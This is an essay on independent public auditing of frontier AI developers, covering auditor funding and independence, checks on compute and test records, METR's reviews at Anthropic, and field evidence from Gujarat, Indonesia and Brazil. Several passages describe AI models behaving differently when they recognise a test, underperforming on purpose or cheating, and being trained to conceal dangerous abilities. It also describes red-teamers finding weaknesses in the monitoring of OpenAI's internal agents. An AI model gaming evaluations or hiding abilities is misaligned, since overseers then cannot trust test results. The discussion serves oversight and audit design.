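In 2025, while the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) was investigating whether the administration had unlawfully withheld funds, the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill that would have cut GAO's budget from about $812 million a year to $415 million. The bill would also have barred GAO from suing over withheld funds without Congress's permission. The Senate proposed keeping the budget level, and the law Congress passed that November did so.

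That outcome is modestly reassuring, because two chambers and two parties had to agree to halve the budget, and they didn't. But managers who have seen such a bill may hire more cautiously or avoid subjects that annoy the committee's majority, and neither reaction would be visible in the final budget. The effect on AI work could be severe, since an office facing a 50% cut would struggle to keep specialists whom developers would gladly hire. A developer that couldn't persuade the auditor to drop a finding could also lobby a friendly appropriations committee to question the cost of the whole programme.

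In Britain, a commission of MPs examines the National Audit Office's budget separately from the government's spending plans. This limits the Treasury's influence over the office, but not parliament's.

A compulsory levy on developers would remove the annual vote, but American bank supervision shows how a levy can go wrong. The Office of Thrift Supervision drew its funding from fees on the savings institutions it oversaw, and some lenders could choose between it and other supervisors. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its legal form and moved from another federal regulator to the thrift office. Washington Mutual, which collapsed in 2008, had supplied 12 to 15 per cent of the office's revenue. Senate investigators later found that the office had treated the bank leniently for years, and Congress abolished the office.

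If six large developers paid equal shares of an AI auditor's budget, each would provide a larger share than Washington Mutual provided of the Office of Thrift Supervision's. This dependence would matter less if developers could not choose another auditor and if the law set the levy by a formula, based for example on computing power used. The auditor should also keep a reserve so that losing one payer would not force it to lay off staff.

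### CAISSI and the freedom to publish

CAISI, the Commerce Department's model-testing centre, lacks nearly all of these protections. Its head has no fixed term, and its staff need the administration's goodwill to publish.

CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (ABC News, November 2026). In April 2026 the government hired a director and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISSI's parent institute has also served as its acting director since then. The AP also reports that the centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform. In August, members of Congress began asking why.

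Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that a White House office had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report to it informally. Their account is consistent with an earlier Reuters article, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs its science and technology office, and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months before.

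Critics fear the White House could soften or bury findings that a developer dislikes. No one has identified a report that officials altered, but the end of publication is still damaging because outsiders can no longer compare CAISSI's findings with a developer's claims.

There is a serious case for the move. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISSI's leaders closer to where the administration makes AI decisions. A test result has little value if the people deciding on a release never read it. Being closer to the president could also bring the centre prominence and perhaps money, and it needs both because it has $10 million and no permanent head. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of a ministry and lacks an audit office's legal independence, but it has grown much larger than CAISSI with ministers'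 support.

The argument is convincing for a body that advises the government before it acts, but not for one that must judge those actions afterwards, because that body would be reviewing its own advice. The government can reasonably work closely with its testers, as long as someone outside the executive can read their results and publish an opinion on them.

The table sets CAISSI beside GAO and beside the auditors that developers must hire under the Illinois law from 2028.

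| Safeguard | GAO | CAISSI | Auditor under the Illinois law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of head or auditor | President and Senate, with names from a congressional commission | Executive branch | The developer |
| Length of appointment | 15 years, not renewable | No fixed term | Set by contract |
| Early removal | Impeachment, or a joint resolution on stated grounds | Executive branch decides | Depends on the contract |
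| Money | Voted by Congress | Federal funds, $10 million a year | The developer's fee |
| Publication | GAO publishes its own reports | Reports stopped in 2026 | The developer publishes a summary |

### Who pays: the Gujarat experiment

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) provides the best evidence on how to pay auditors. It covers factories in the western Indian state of Gujarat, which required those with high potential to pollute to commission a yearly environmental audit from a private firm. The factory chose and paid the auditor, much as a developer will in Illinois. The auditor measured pollutants in the factory's smoke and waste water and sent the readings to the state's pollution board.

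The researchers worked with the board on 473 factories over two years. They left 240 under the usual system and randomly placed 233 under a new one with four changes:

- the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, so the factory had no choice;
- a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee;
- separate technical teams returned to a random sample of factories and measured the same pollutants again;
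- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the limit for particulates, which are fine particles in smoke. The repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit, which suggests that auditors wrote down numbers that would satisfy the rule.

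Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant. Many of the audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly only under the new one. This is strong evidence that the false reports came from the incentives rather than a lack of skill.

Average pollution from the factories also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much pollution varied between factories). Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. That makes sense, because the pollution board reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so accurate readings put those factories at the greatest risk.

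The study has two limits that matter for AI. First, the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. A legislature that copied only the central fund and still let developers choose their auditors might see much less benefit. Second, accuracy may be harder to reward in AI audits. Another team can remeasure particulates with the same instrument and expect a similar number, but two competent, honest teams might disagree about whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

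Another difficulty is that frontier AI has far fewer auditors and companies than Gujarat, which had hundreds of factories and many audit firms. Even if a regulator randomly assigned a handful of evaluators to six large developers, the same pairs would meet repeatedly, so each evaluator would still have some reason to stay on good terms with each company. Re-auditing a sample of models looks more practical. At 20 major models a year, re-auditing one in five would mean four extra audits, each by a second team with the same access as the first.

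The experiment counts heavily against the system in Illinois and under the White House accord, where the developer chooses and hires its auditor. It doesn't show that auditors should be public employees, because the auditors who became honest were the same private firms under different rules. It is compatible with either a public auditor or private ones whom a regulator assigns and pays. A public office gets two of the four changes automatically, since developers neither choose it nor pay it directly. It would still need someone to repeat a sample of its work, because public auditors can also become lazy or want jobs at the companies they examine.

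### Evidence still missing

The succession at GAO should provide early evidence of whether its appointment process protects its independence. If the Senate confirms Ueland, GAO's later findings can be compared with its earlier record on withheld funds. A sudden end to findings against the administration while similar disputes continued would suggest that the office had lost its independence. If the nomination lapses and the commission meets in 2027 but again fails to agree on someone before the post has been vacant for two years, Congress would have good reason to give an AI auditor a board instead of a single head.

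No court has ruled on a president's attempt to dismiss a Comptroller General. A ruling against the president would confirm that Congress is the safest place for a US auditor. A ruling for the president would remove most of GAO's advantage over an executive commission, and Congress might then do better to rely on several private auditors, since no single official could dismiss them all.

A legislature could test directly whether auditors are more lenient when the developer chooses and pays them. Six developers are too few to divide into two groups, but the legislature could randomise individual safety claims. If 20 models a year each came with five important claims, there would be 100 to audit. Auditors chosen and paid by the developer would examine half, and auditors assigned and paid by a regulator would examine the rest. A third team would recheck a sample from each half without knowing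 which kind of auditor had examined each claim. If the developers' auditors had approved many more claims that failed the recheck, the Gujarat result would hold for AI. Illinois could run this experiment from 2028 if it amended its law, because each developer will need an annual audit anyway.

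## Can a training run or a safety claim be audited?

An auditor with full access could already check whether a developer ran a particular safety test and roughly how much computing power it used to train a model. The auditor could not certify that a frontier model is safe, because experts have not agreed on what evidence would show that.

Financial auditors usually have accepted rules for judging a claim. If a software company sells a one-year subscription in December, accounting rules determine how much of the price counts as that year's revenue, and two competent accountants should arrive at the same figure. An auditor checking the claim that a model gives no meaningful help to someone making a biological weapon might find that 10 per cent of novices complete a difficult laboratory step without the model and 15 per cent with it. No accepted rule determines whether that difference is meaningful,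 how many novices the trial needs, or how skilled they should be, so two honest auditors could disagree about the same results.

A developer's own safety policy can supply audit criteria, but the developer can rewrite it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the company's previous report. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold as it learns more, but an auditor should judge each decision against the version of the policy in force at the time and report any later change, because otherwise a developer could pass its audit by changing the threshold.

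### Four kinds of claim

Some claims are much easier to audit than others.

| What the developer claims | Example | What the auditor would examine | Auditable now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It took a particular step | It ran a cyberattack test before release | Dated logs and the version of the model tested | Yes, if the logs are intact |
| A quantity is right | The training run used a stated amount of computing power | Hardware, electricity and training records | Yes, within a margin |
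| A process works | Monitoring catches dangerous use | Past cases, and attempts to get round the monitoring | Partly |
| A model is safe | The model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe | Test results and the reasoning built on them | Only whether the evidence supports the claim |

An auditor should check even a claim that a safeguard was running. In August Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the screening done by a classifier, a program that checks a model's use for dangerous content. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists. An auditor might have found it without any theory of AI safety, by comparing the traffic the classifier was supposed to screen with the traffic it did screen.

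An auditor can test whether a process works by trying to defeat it. METR and Redwood Research, which also studies AI risk, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors its internal AI agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected production, but METR has not verified this. Such a test can prove that a process has vulnerabilities, but it can't prove that there are none, because the testers may have missed some.

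Claims about safety itself are the hardest to audit. One of Anthropic's eight claims about misalignment, meaning a model acting on aims its developer did not intend, is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". The company supports this with four lines of argument, including its experience with earlier models and its assessment of the current ones. An auditor cannot observe whether "very unlikely" is correct, but it can examine whether all four arguments might fail for the same reason. Suppose, for illustration, that each of four checks misses a problem 30 per cent of the time. All four would miss it less than 1 per cent of the time if they failed independently, but could miss it up to 30 per cent of the time if they shared the same weakness.

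### Checking a declared training run

Suppose a developer declares that it trained a model on 20,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the logs show 40 per cent utilisation, which means the chips did useful work at 40 per cent of their maximum rate. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the run used about:

20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations

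The auditor can now compare this estimate with the developer's figure. Utilisation is the least certain input, and a range of 35 to 45 per cent gives 5.4 to 7.0 × 10²⁵ operations. At 100 per cent, which no real run achieves, the chips could perform 1.6 × 10²⁶. If the developer had declared or logged 2 × 10²⁶, the run could not have happened on this hardware in this time. A figure of 1.2 × 10²⁶ would need 77 per cent utilisation throughout, so the auditor would ask for an explanation. Possible innocent explanations are that the developer added chips halfway through, included abandoned runs in the total, or used less precise arithmetic, which lets many chips work about twice as fast.

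The auditor can also estimate the total from the model's size and training data. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) for each token (a word or part of a word in the training data). A model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would need about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. The parameter count comes from the configuration files and the token count from the data logs, so this estimate doesn't depend on the hardware records. Electricity bills provide evidence from outside the company. If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, the run would use about 65 gigawatt-hours. To fake the total, a developer would have to make all these records consistent.

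A developer is more likely to understate its computing power than to exaggerate it, particularly if a law applied only to runs above a threshold such as 10²⁶ operations. The auditor would therefore need to account for all the developer's chips, including those outside the declared run. If the developer had 100,000 chips, the other 80,000 could perform 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations in the same 90 days at the same utilisation, which is four times the declared run and enough to train a much larger model in secret. Those chips might all have been running existing models for customers, but the auditor would want to see the records.

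Anthropic counts compute and training information as commercially sensitive (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026), so a public auditor might publish only whether the records agreed and the size of any unexplained difference.

### Sampling the test records

Suppose the same developer used the results from 10,000 safety test records in its published claims. The auditor draws 59 records at random and checks each result against the model's original answers. All 59 are accurate.

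If the developer had misreported 5 per cent of the records, the chance that all 59 sampled records were accurate would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8 per cent. At any higher rate of misreporting, the chance would be lower. The auditor can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below 5 per cent. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent, it would need a sample of 299 records, all accurate.

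If one of the 59 records is wrong, the limit rises to nearly 8 per cent. The auditor shouldn't then draw more records until the result looks better. To allow for one error and still support the 5 per cent limit, the auditor would need to plan from the start to test 93 records.

A rate below 5 per cent may not be very reassuring, because it still allows almost 500 false records out of 10,000. If the developer had altered only the record showing that the model could design a pathogen, a sample of 59 would have just a 0.6 per cent chance of including it. The auditor should therefore also check the records that matter most, such as results close to a danger threshold and tests that the developer repeated shortly before release. These records can't count towards the 59, because the calculation works only for a random sample.

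### What the records leave out

The sample also covers only the records on the developer's list. If staff deleted the records of 200 embarrassing tests before the auditor arrived, the remaining records could all be accurate. To look for missing tests, the auditor can choose jobs at random from the log of what the computers ran and ask for the matching test records. The developer would need to explain any job without one. But this check fails if the developer ran the tests on rented computers it didn't disclose, just as the training calculation fails if the developer hides a data centre. Brundage and colleagues accept this risk at their two lower assurance levels.

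A model can also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Anthropic's August report listed as a limitation that this evaluation awareness might be more common than the company believed. A model might, for example, refuse every harmful request in a safety test, then help with the same requests in ordinary use. The developer's records of the test would be complete and accurate, but an auditor who confirmed them would still mislead readers about how the model behaves.

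METR has tried to reduce this uncertainty. When it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, it used AI to review the reasoning the model wrote out as it worked. The review helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and also revealed many instances of cheating. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" also made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). A public auditor could require such answers under oath and check a sample of them against the files. Even so, METR expected that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

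### What public auditors have done with algorithms

SAIs have some experience with simpler systems. Five European audit offices issued joint guidance on machine learning in 2020 and updated it in 2023, according to the *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI* from Norway's audit office, Riksrevisjonen. The guidance contains a catalogue of audit questions and suggested methods. The *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* from Germany's audit office, the Bundesrechnungshof, describes a companion tool that lets auditors build a questionnaire for a particular system.

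Beckstrom, a data scientist at the Norwegian audit office, argues in *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms* that much of the work needs no deep knowledge of AI. He would begin by asking whether an agency had a clear goal for the system and could maintain it after the consultants left. Other questions are more technical, such as whether developers tested a model on the same data they used to train it, which would probably make its score too high. Frontier developers can make this mistake on a larger scale if test questions appear in the huge amount of text they train on, so this part of the catalogue would apply well to them.

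The guidance depends on good documentation, which should let a skilled auditor reproduce the model's development. According to the National Audit Office's *How to audit artificial intelligence models*, it also warns that developers may focus on improving a numerical score and neglect legal compliance, transparency and fairness. When the British office introduced the guidance, it had found few machine-learning systems making decisions in government.

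The Netherlands Court of Audit has audited algorithms that the Dutch government uses. Finding that the government had no basic requirements for algorithms, the court wrote some in 2021 after consulting many public bodies. It then applied them to nine algorithms in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). Three met all the requirements, including one that matched traffic fines to vehicle registrations and one that decided whether people were medically fit to drive.

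The other six failed, mostly for ordinary reasons. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The office responsible for identity data could not independently verify that its algorithm judged the quality of passport photographs correctly, which could lead to discrimination. The police did not check for bias in a system that predicted where crime was likely. The Court had looked for systems with high risk or wide effects, so the result doesn't mean that two-thirds of Dutch government algorithms would fail.

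The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) reports that the junior minister for digitisation promised immediate action. The Court found the responses of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying", however, because they seemed to conflict with the minister's intentions. The Court's later *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) reports that 70 government organisations disclosed 433 AI systems but had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of them. It adds that the organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk. An AI developer has the same incentive if a high-risk label brings a stricter audit.

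GAO took a broader approach in its 2021 accountability framework, which it developed with experts from government, industry and non-profits. The framework covers governance, data, performance and monitoring. Under governance, for example, it calls on organisations to set clear goals and consult a range of affected people. GAO could ask a frontier developer similar questions, but it would learn how well the company manages its models, not how dangerous they are.

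All these government systems are far simpler than frontier models. An algorithm that matches fines to number plates has one task and a right answer for each case, so an auditor can count its mistakes. That is harder with a frontier model, which may write software in one conversation and discuss virology in the next. The Dutch checks on access and responsibility would still be useful, since a developer that doesn't know who can reach a model's weights can't credibly claim to have secured them. The Dutch case also shows that an audit office can write workable criteria where none exist, at least for management and control.

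### METR's work at Anthropic

Two documents that METR published on 5 November 2026 are the closest thing yet to an audit of a frontier safety claim. Both concern AI's role in speeding up Anthropic's research, which matters because dangerous abilities could arrive before safeguards are ready. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports METR's own measurement of the acceleration. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) tests what the company said about it in August. Public auditors use the same two approaches, direct measurement and attestation.

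METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, or roughly six months of one person's work on a single subject. According to Bot Mutiny, METR held about 15 interviews and took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which included training metrics, the computing power used in different kinds of training, scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future one. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given access to them, so it worked mainly from files and interviews, much as an SAI would.

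For the direct measurement, METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. It found that the scores of the company's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

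METR combined this with other evidence, much of it confidential. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff had estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR treated this as very loose evidence. Faster individual work may not speed up model improvement by the same amount, because an experiment that takes an hour to write instead of a day may still have to wait for a training run.

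The review of the August report produced a clearer audit finding. In the public version, as Brinsa reports, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speed-up above two seemed plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public version could not have known how much less certain Anthropic was in the private one.

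As in an ordinary audit, METR could also reject an argument because the evidence was weak. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject, partly because a staff survey had too small a sample and poorly framed questions. METR could judge that the survey proved little without settling how much acceleration would be dangerous.

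Access made a large difference to what METR could check. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on the internal report for METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but made no redactions. METR saw much more for the November assessment, but Anthropic's redactions meant it could publish little of its best evidence. It did publish a table describing the redacted material, which included estimates of progress in algorithms and details of what might slow research down.

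During the project, Anthropic also cancelled one planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. It did so before METR had reached a conclusion, so the decision is not evidence that the company was hiding a bad result. But the split is a quantity, and METR could probably have established it from the company's hardware records more firmly than any benchmark could measure acceleration. An SAI with statutory access could have insisted on finishing the check.

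### A developer's own auditors

Much of the evidence an outside auditor needs would be easier to collect from within the company, as events happen. An internal audit team, separate from the staff who build safeguards or test models, could collect it. The team should report to a board committee rather than to the head of research, who may want to release the next model quickly.

The team could record every safety test when it starts, before anyone knows the result. That would make it much harder to leave out a bad result later. It could check every month that each safeguard was running where the company said it was, which might have shortened Anthropic's eleven-month gap considerably. It could also examine sensitive material, such as model weights, without sending a copy outside the building.

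An SAI could check the internal audit team's work by sampling it. Suppose the team had checked 1,000 test records in a year. If the SAI rechecked 59 of them at random and agreed with the team every time, it could be 95 per cent confident that the team was wrong on fewer than 5 per cent of the 1,000. It could then spend more of its time on the claims with the greatest potential for harm.

A developer could staff its internal audit team with employees, add outside specialists, or hire a firm to do all the work. Employees know the systems best but depend on the company for their careers. An outside firm may bring skills the company lacks, but each extra person with access to the weights adds a security risk. None of these arrangements protects against senior managers who agree to hide something, because those managers control the team's pay and access. An AI reviewer has a similar weakness.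 Anthropic's August report includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of its misalignment assessment, but a hidden flaw in Claude could also distort the review.

### The risk of false assurance

Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing AI companies is premature. Cotra says that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, and that no company makes public claims that cover all the important questions. Even when a model does well on an alignment test, it is hard to tell whether the model is well behaved or has only learned to do well on such tests. Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible so that other scientists can judge it.

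A premature audit could do harm. If an auditor confirms that a developer ran every test in its policy, a minister or a hospital may conclude that the model is safe. The developer may advertise the result, and a legislature may put off stronger rules. The word "audit" adds to the confusion. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* points out that "algorithmic audit" has no settled meaning, and that a law requiring one may mean anything from a company's self-assessment to a rigorous independent review.

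Careful wording has limited effect because readers drop qualifications. METR limited its November conclusion to well-specified tasks and gave a wide range. But *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by Scripps News, reported in its summary line that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year before.

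Supporters of audit can reply that an auditor could start with specific claims, without first assessing safety as a whole. It can check whether a classifier ran, how much computing power a training run used, and whether a published summary matches the full results. If these checks wait until scientists agree on how to measure the risk of losing control of AI, developers can go on making claims that nobody tests. Public auditors can also disclaim an opinion, and a law could require an AI auditor to list on the first page of every report the claims it could not assess.

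Auditing can also help produce the missing criteria. After the Dutch court wrote its requirements and tested them on nine systems, ministries knew what documentation an auditor would expect. Developers would have a stronger reason to make precise claims if an auditor published a list of the claims that were too vague to check.

Cotra's objection is right about claims that a model is safe, and an auditor should not give a general opinion on them yet. The objection is much weaker against audits of records and quantities. Cotra also thinks outsiders could usefully verify commitments and check compliance with safety policies, so the disagreement is partly about what to do first. A public auditor could check specific claims now and also publish the evidence that researchers need to develop better tests, as far as security and trade secrets allow. Its reports would need to separate audit findings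 from experimental results, so that nobody mistakes an early experiment for a clean audit.

### A trial with planted faults

A trial could show how much auditors can find. With a developer's help, an organisation outside the audit would prepare a realistic set of files and hide faults in them. It might alter 59 test records, delete several test runs from the list, and leave one large training run out of the declared total. It would also supply several models, some trained to conceal a dangerous ability during tests. Two audit teams, working separately, would then examine the files and models without knowing how many faults there were or where.

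If a team found all 59 altered records, legislators could be 95 per cent confident that it would miss fewer than 5 per cent of such alterations, provided that the planted faults resembled real ones. If both teams also found the deleted tests and the undeclared training run, legislators would have good grounds to require audits of records and computing power. Failure would suggest that developers need to keep better logs before an audit law can do much good.

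The models would be a harder test. If the teams caught the altered records but missed the concealed abilities, a law should limit the auditor's formal opinions to records, quantities and processes. If the teams saw the same evidence but disagreed about which models were safe, the criteria would need more work. There would be a reasonable case for letting an auditor give an opinion on safety itself only if both teams repeatedly identified the dangerous models without flagging the harmless ones. Organisers would have to repeat the trial as models improved, since a method that exposed concealment in one generation might fail in the next.

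## Does an audit without enforcement powers change behaviour?

An SAI that finds a false statement usually can't punish whoever made it. It recommends a remedy, publishes its report and leaves enforcement to others. Field studies in Indonesia and Brazil show that such audits can still reduce wrongdoing, because officials fear what voters, neighbours and prosecutors will do with the findings. But the effects are moderate, and some audits have led officials to spend less or to avoid the procedures that auditors check most closely.

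### How a finding leads to action

Fear of exposure can change behaviour before the auditor arrives, since an official who expects someone to check a road project's invoices against the finished road may decide not to steal. Once a report is published, voters can remove a politician, legislators can question officials at a hearing, and prosecutors can open a case. Section 16 of the Lima Declaration requires publication partly because INTOSAI expected wide discussion of a report to "enhance opportunities for enforcing the findings".

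The auditor can also keep asking whether its recommendations have been carried out. GAO has a public database of open recommendations, which congressional committees can search before hearings and budget decisions. GAO closes a recommendation only if the agency has carried it out, at least in substance, or if events have made it irrelevant. Under GAO's 2004 protocols, an agency's head had 60 days to tell Congress what the agency had done about a report. When GAO's investigators found a possible crime, they passed the evidence to the Justice Department or another law enforcement body.

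### Village roads in Indonesia

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) tested the effect of threatening an audit in 608 villages on Java. Each was about to surface a dirt road with public money, typically about $8,800. The government's development audit agency normally checked about 4 per cent of such projects. Olken randomly chose some subdistricts and told their villages before building began that auditors would certainly come and would read out their findings at an open village meeting.

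To measure theft, engineers dug ten holes in each finished road and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors collected local prices and asked workers what the project had paid them. Olken then compared the estimated cost with the village's accounts. Some material always gets lost in construction, so he built four short test roads to find out how much.

In villages with the usual audit risk, 27.7 per cent of the reported spending on roads was missing. In villages certain to be audited, the figure was 19.2 per cent. This reduction of 8.5 percentage points, or about 30 per cent, narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. When Olken included culverts, retaining walls and similar works, the reduction was 9.1 points and was statistically significant.

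The threat of an audit seems to have caused the difference. Corrections by the auditors can't explain it, because villages they visited during construction did no better than villages they visited only after the engineers had measured the road.

Almost a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain, probably because the auditors rarely found enough to convict anyone. They reported faults in 90 per cent of villages, but these were mostly paperwork faults, such as a badly kept ledger. Audits had the strongest effect where the village head faced re-election within two years. Projects under audit also gave more jobs to officials' relatives, a practice the auditors did not check for.

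Villages that got better marks from the auditors for administration had less money missing, but marks for the physical road were not linked to missing money. This is encouraging for an AI auditor that would start with records.

### Mayors in Brazil

Since 2003, Brazil's federal comptroller has chosen municipalities by public lottery and sent teams of 10 to 15 auditors to examine how they used federal money. It publishes the findings and sends them to prosecutors, the police and the Federal Court of Accounts, which is Brazil's SAI. The comptroller is part of the executive and so lacks an SAI's independence, but it too leaves others to punish mayors who misuse the money.

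*Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (Ferraz and Finan, 2008) used the lottery to measure the effect of publicity. It compared 373 first-term mayors, some audited before the 2004 elections and others afterwards, when voters could no longer react. On average, an audit before the election made no significant difference to a mayor's chance of re-election. But if the auditors had reported two corrupt acts, that chance fell by 7 percentage points, and with three it fell by almost 14. Voters apparently expected some corruption and punished only mayors who were more corrupt than expected.

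The audit findings also had to reach voters. In places with one local radio station, a report of two violations lowered a mayor's chance of re-election by 11 percentage points, while a clean report raised it by 17.

Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, compared municipalities that the lottery had selected before with municipalities facing their first audit in the same round. Those with an earlier audit had 8 per cent fewer acts of corruption. An audit also raised the likelihood of later legal action (a police crackdown or a mayor's conviction) by 20 per cent.

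They then used a statistical model to separate electoral pressure from other deterrents. A Brazilian mayor in a second consecutive term can't stand again but can still go to prison, so comparing first-term and second-term mayors helps to show what each group fears. They used the model to estimate how much more corruption there would be if audits no longer raised the legal risk, and how much more if audits no longer informed voters. Legal risk accounted for 72 per cent of the reduction in corruption, electoral pressure for 28 per cent, and the replacement of corrupt mayors by honest ones for less than 1 per cent.

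These shares do not cleanly separate the effect of prosecution from that of publicity, because the "legal" share covers every penalty except losing an election, including damage to a mayor's reputation. Publicity also spread the fear of legal action. When a neighbouring municipality was audited, corruption fell by 7.5 per cent in places with a local AM radio station, with no detectable effect in places without local media. Simpler comparisons by Avis and colleagues also pointed to legal risk, but with wide margins of error.

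A separate experiment supports the main result. In 2009 the comptroller warned 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later, which raised their annual audit risk by about 20 percentage points. *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction* (Zamboni and Litschig, 2011) found that corruption in procurement fell.

The Brazilian results suggest that an auditor without powers of punishment works best where courts can punish wrongdoing. Fear of punishment can stop officials from stealing, but it doesn't make them more competent, and Avis and colleagues found that the audits had no measurable effect on mismanagement, such as poor storage of medical equipment.

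### Avoiding the auditor

Officials can also respond to audits by doing less. *The Dark Side of the Contract* (Lichand and Fernandes, 2019) followed individual contracts in the Brazilian state of São Paulo. Where the officials had been through an audit but the supplier had not, spending fell by as much as 29 per cent. Suppliers moved their business, and their over-invoicing, to other municipalities. Audits appear to make over-invoicing about 6 per cent less likely in a comparison that ignores this movement, but 0.65 per cent more likely in one that includes it.

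The evidence on how audits affect health is mixed. Research has linked audits to fewer hospital beds and lower vaccination coverage, but national birth and death records point to fewer infant deaths after audits. The evidence that spending falls after audits is stronger. Diaz (2023), in *Mayors Reduce Spending in Response to Increased Monitoring to Minimize Electoral Backlash*, attributes the fall to mayors who want to avoid a backlash from voters.

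Some of the caution came from fear of honest mistakes. Officials whom the comptroller had trained in procurement made fewer invoicing errors and did not cut their spending on new contracts. An audit law might therefore do less harm if the auditor also taught people how to comply.

Chile shows how an audit checklist can push officials away from the practice auditors want to encourage. Under the Lima Declaration, auditors should treat public tendering as the most suitable way to get a good offer and find out why an agency has not used it. Chile's comptroller also wanted more auctions, but its checklist had 53 checks for auctions and only four to seven for direct contracts, in which an agency picks the supplier itself.

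*Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2023) compared public bodies just above and just below cutoffs in the secret scores that the comptroller used to help choose whom to audit. Audited bodies moved from auctions to direct contracts, often by declaring an emergency. Competition fell, and existing suppliers won more of the work. In additional audits that recorded every check, auditors made more than twice as many checks on auctions as on comparable direct contracts and found twice as many faults.

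An AI auditor could easily make the same mistake. A developer that runs 200 documented safety tests gives an auditor far more to criticise than one that runs 20. If each fault counts against the developer, its lawyers may advise it to test less, write less down and make vaguer claims. The auditor should therefore spend as much effort on missing tests as on flawed ones, and ask developers to explain why they left out any important test.

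### GAO's count of its own results

Agencies typically carry out more than 75 per cent of GAO's recommendations, according to Global Government Forum's *GAO highlights 97 new recommendations to cut US federal government costs*. GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report, Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reports $62.7 billion in financial benefits, down from $67.5 billion in fiscal year 2024. In fiscal year 2025, GAO made 1,833 new recommendations and testified to Congress 46 times.

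GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* (2026) reports that by March 2026, Congress and the agencies had fully dealt with 1,538 of the 2,148 recommendations in a long-running series on duplicated and overlapping programmes, and partly dealt with another 124.

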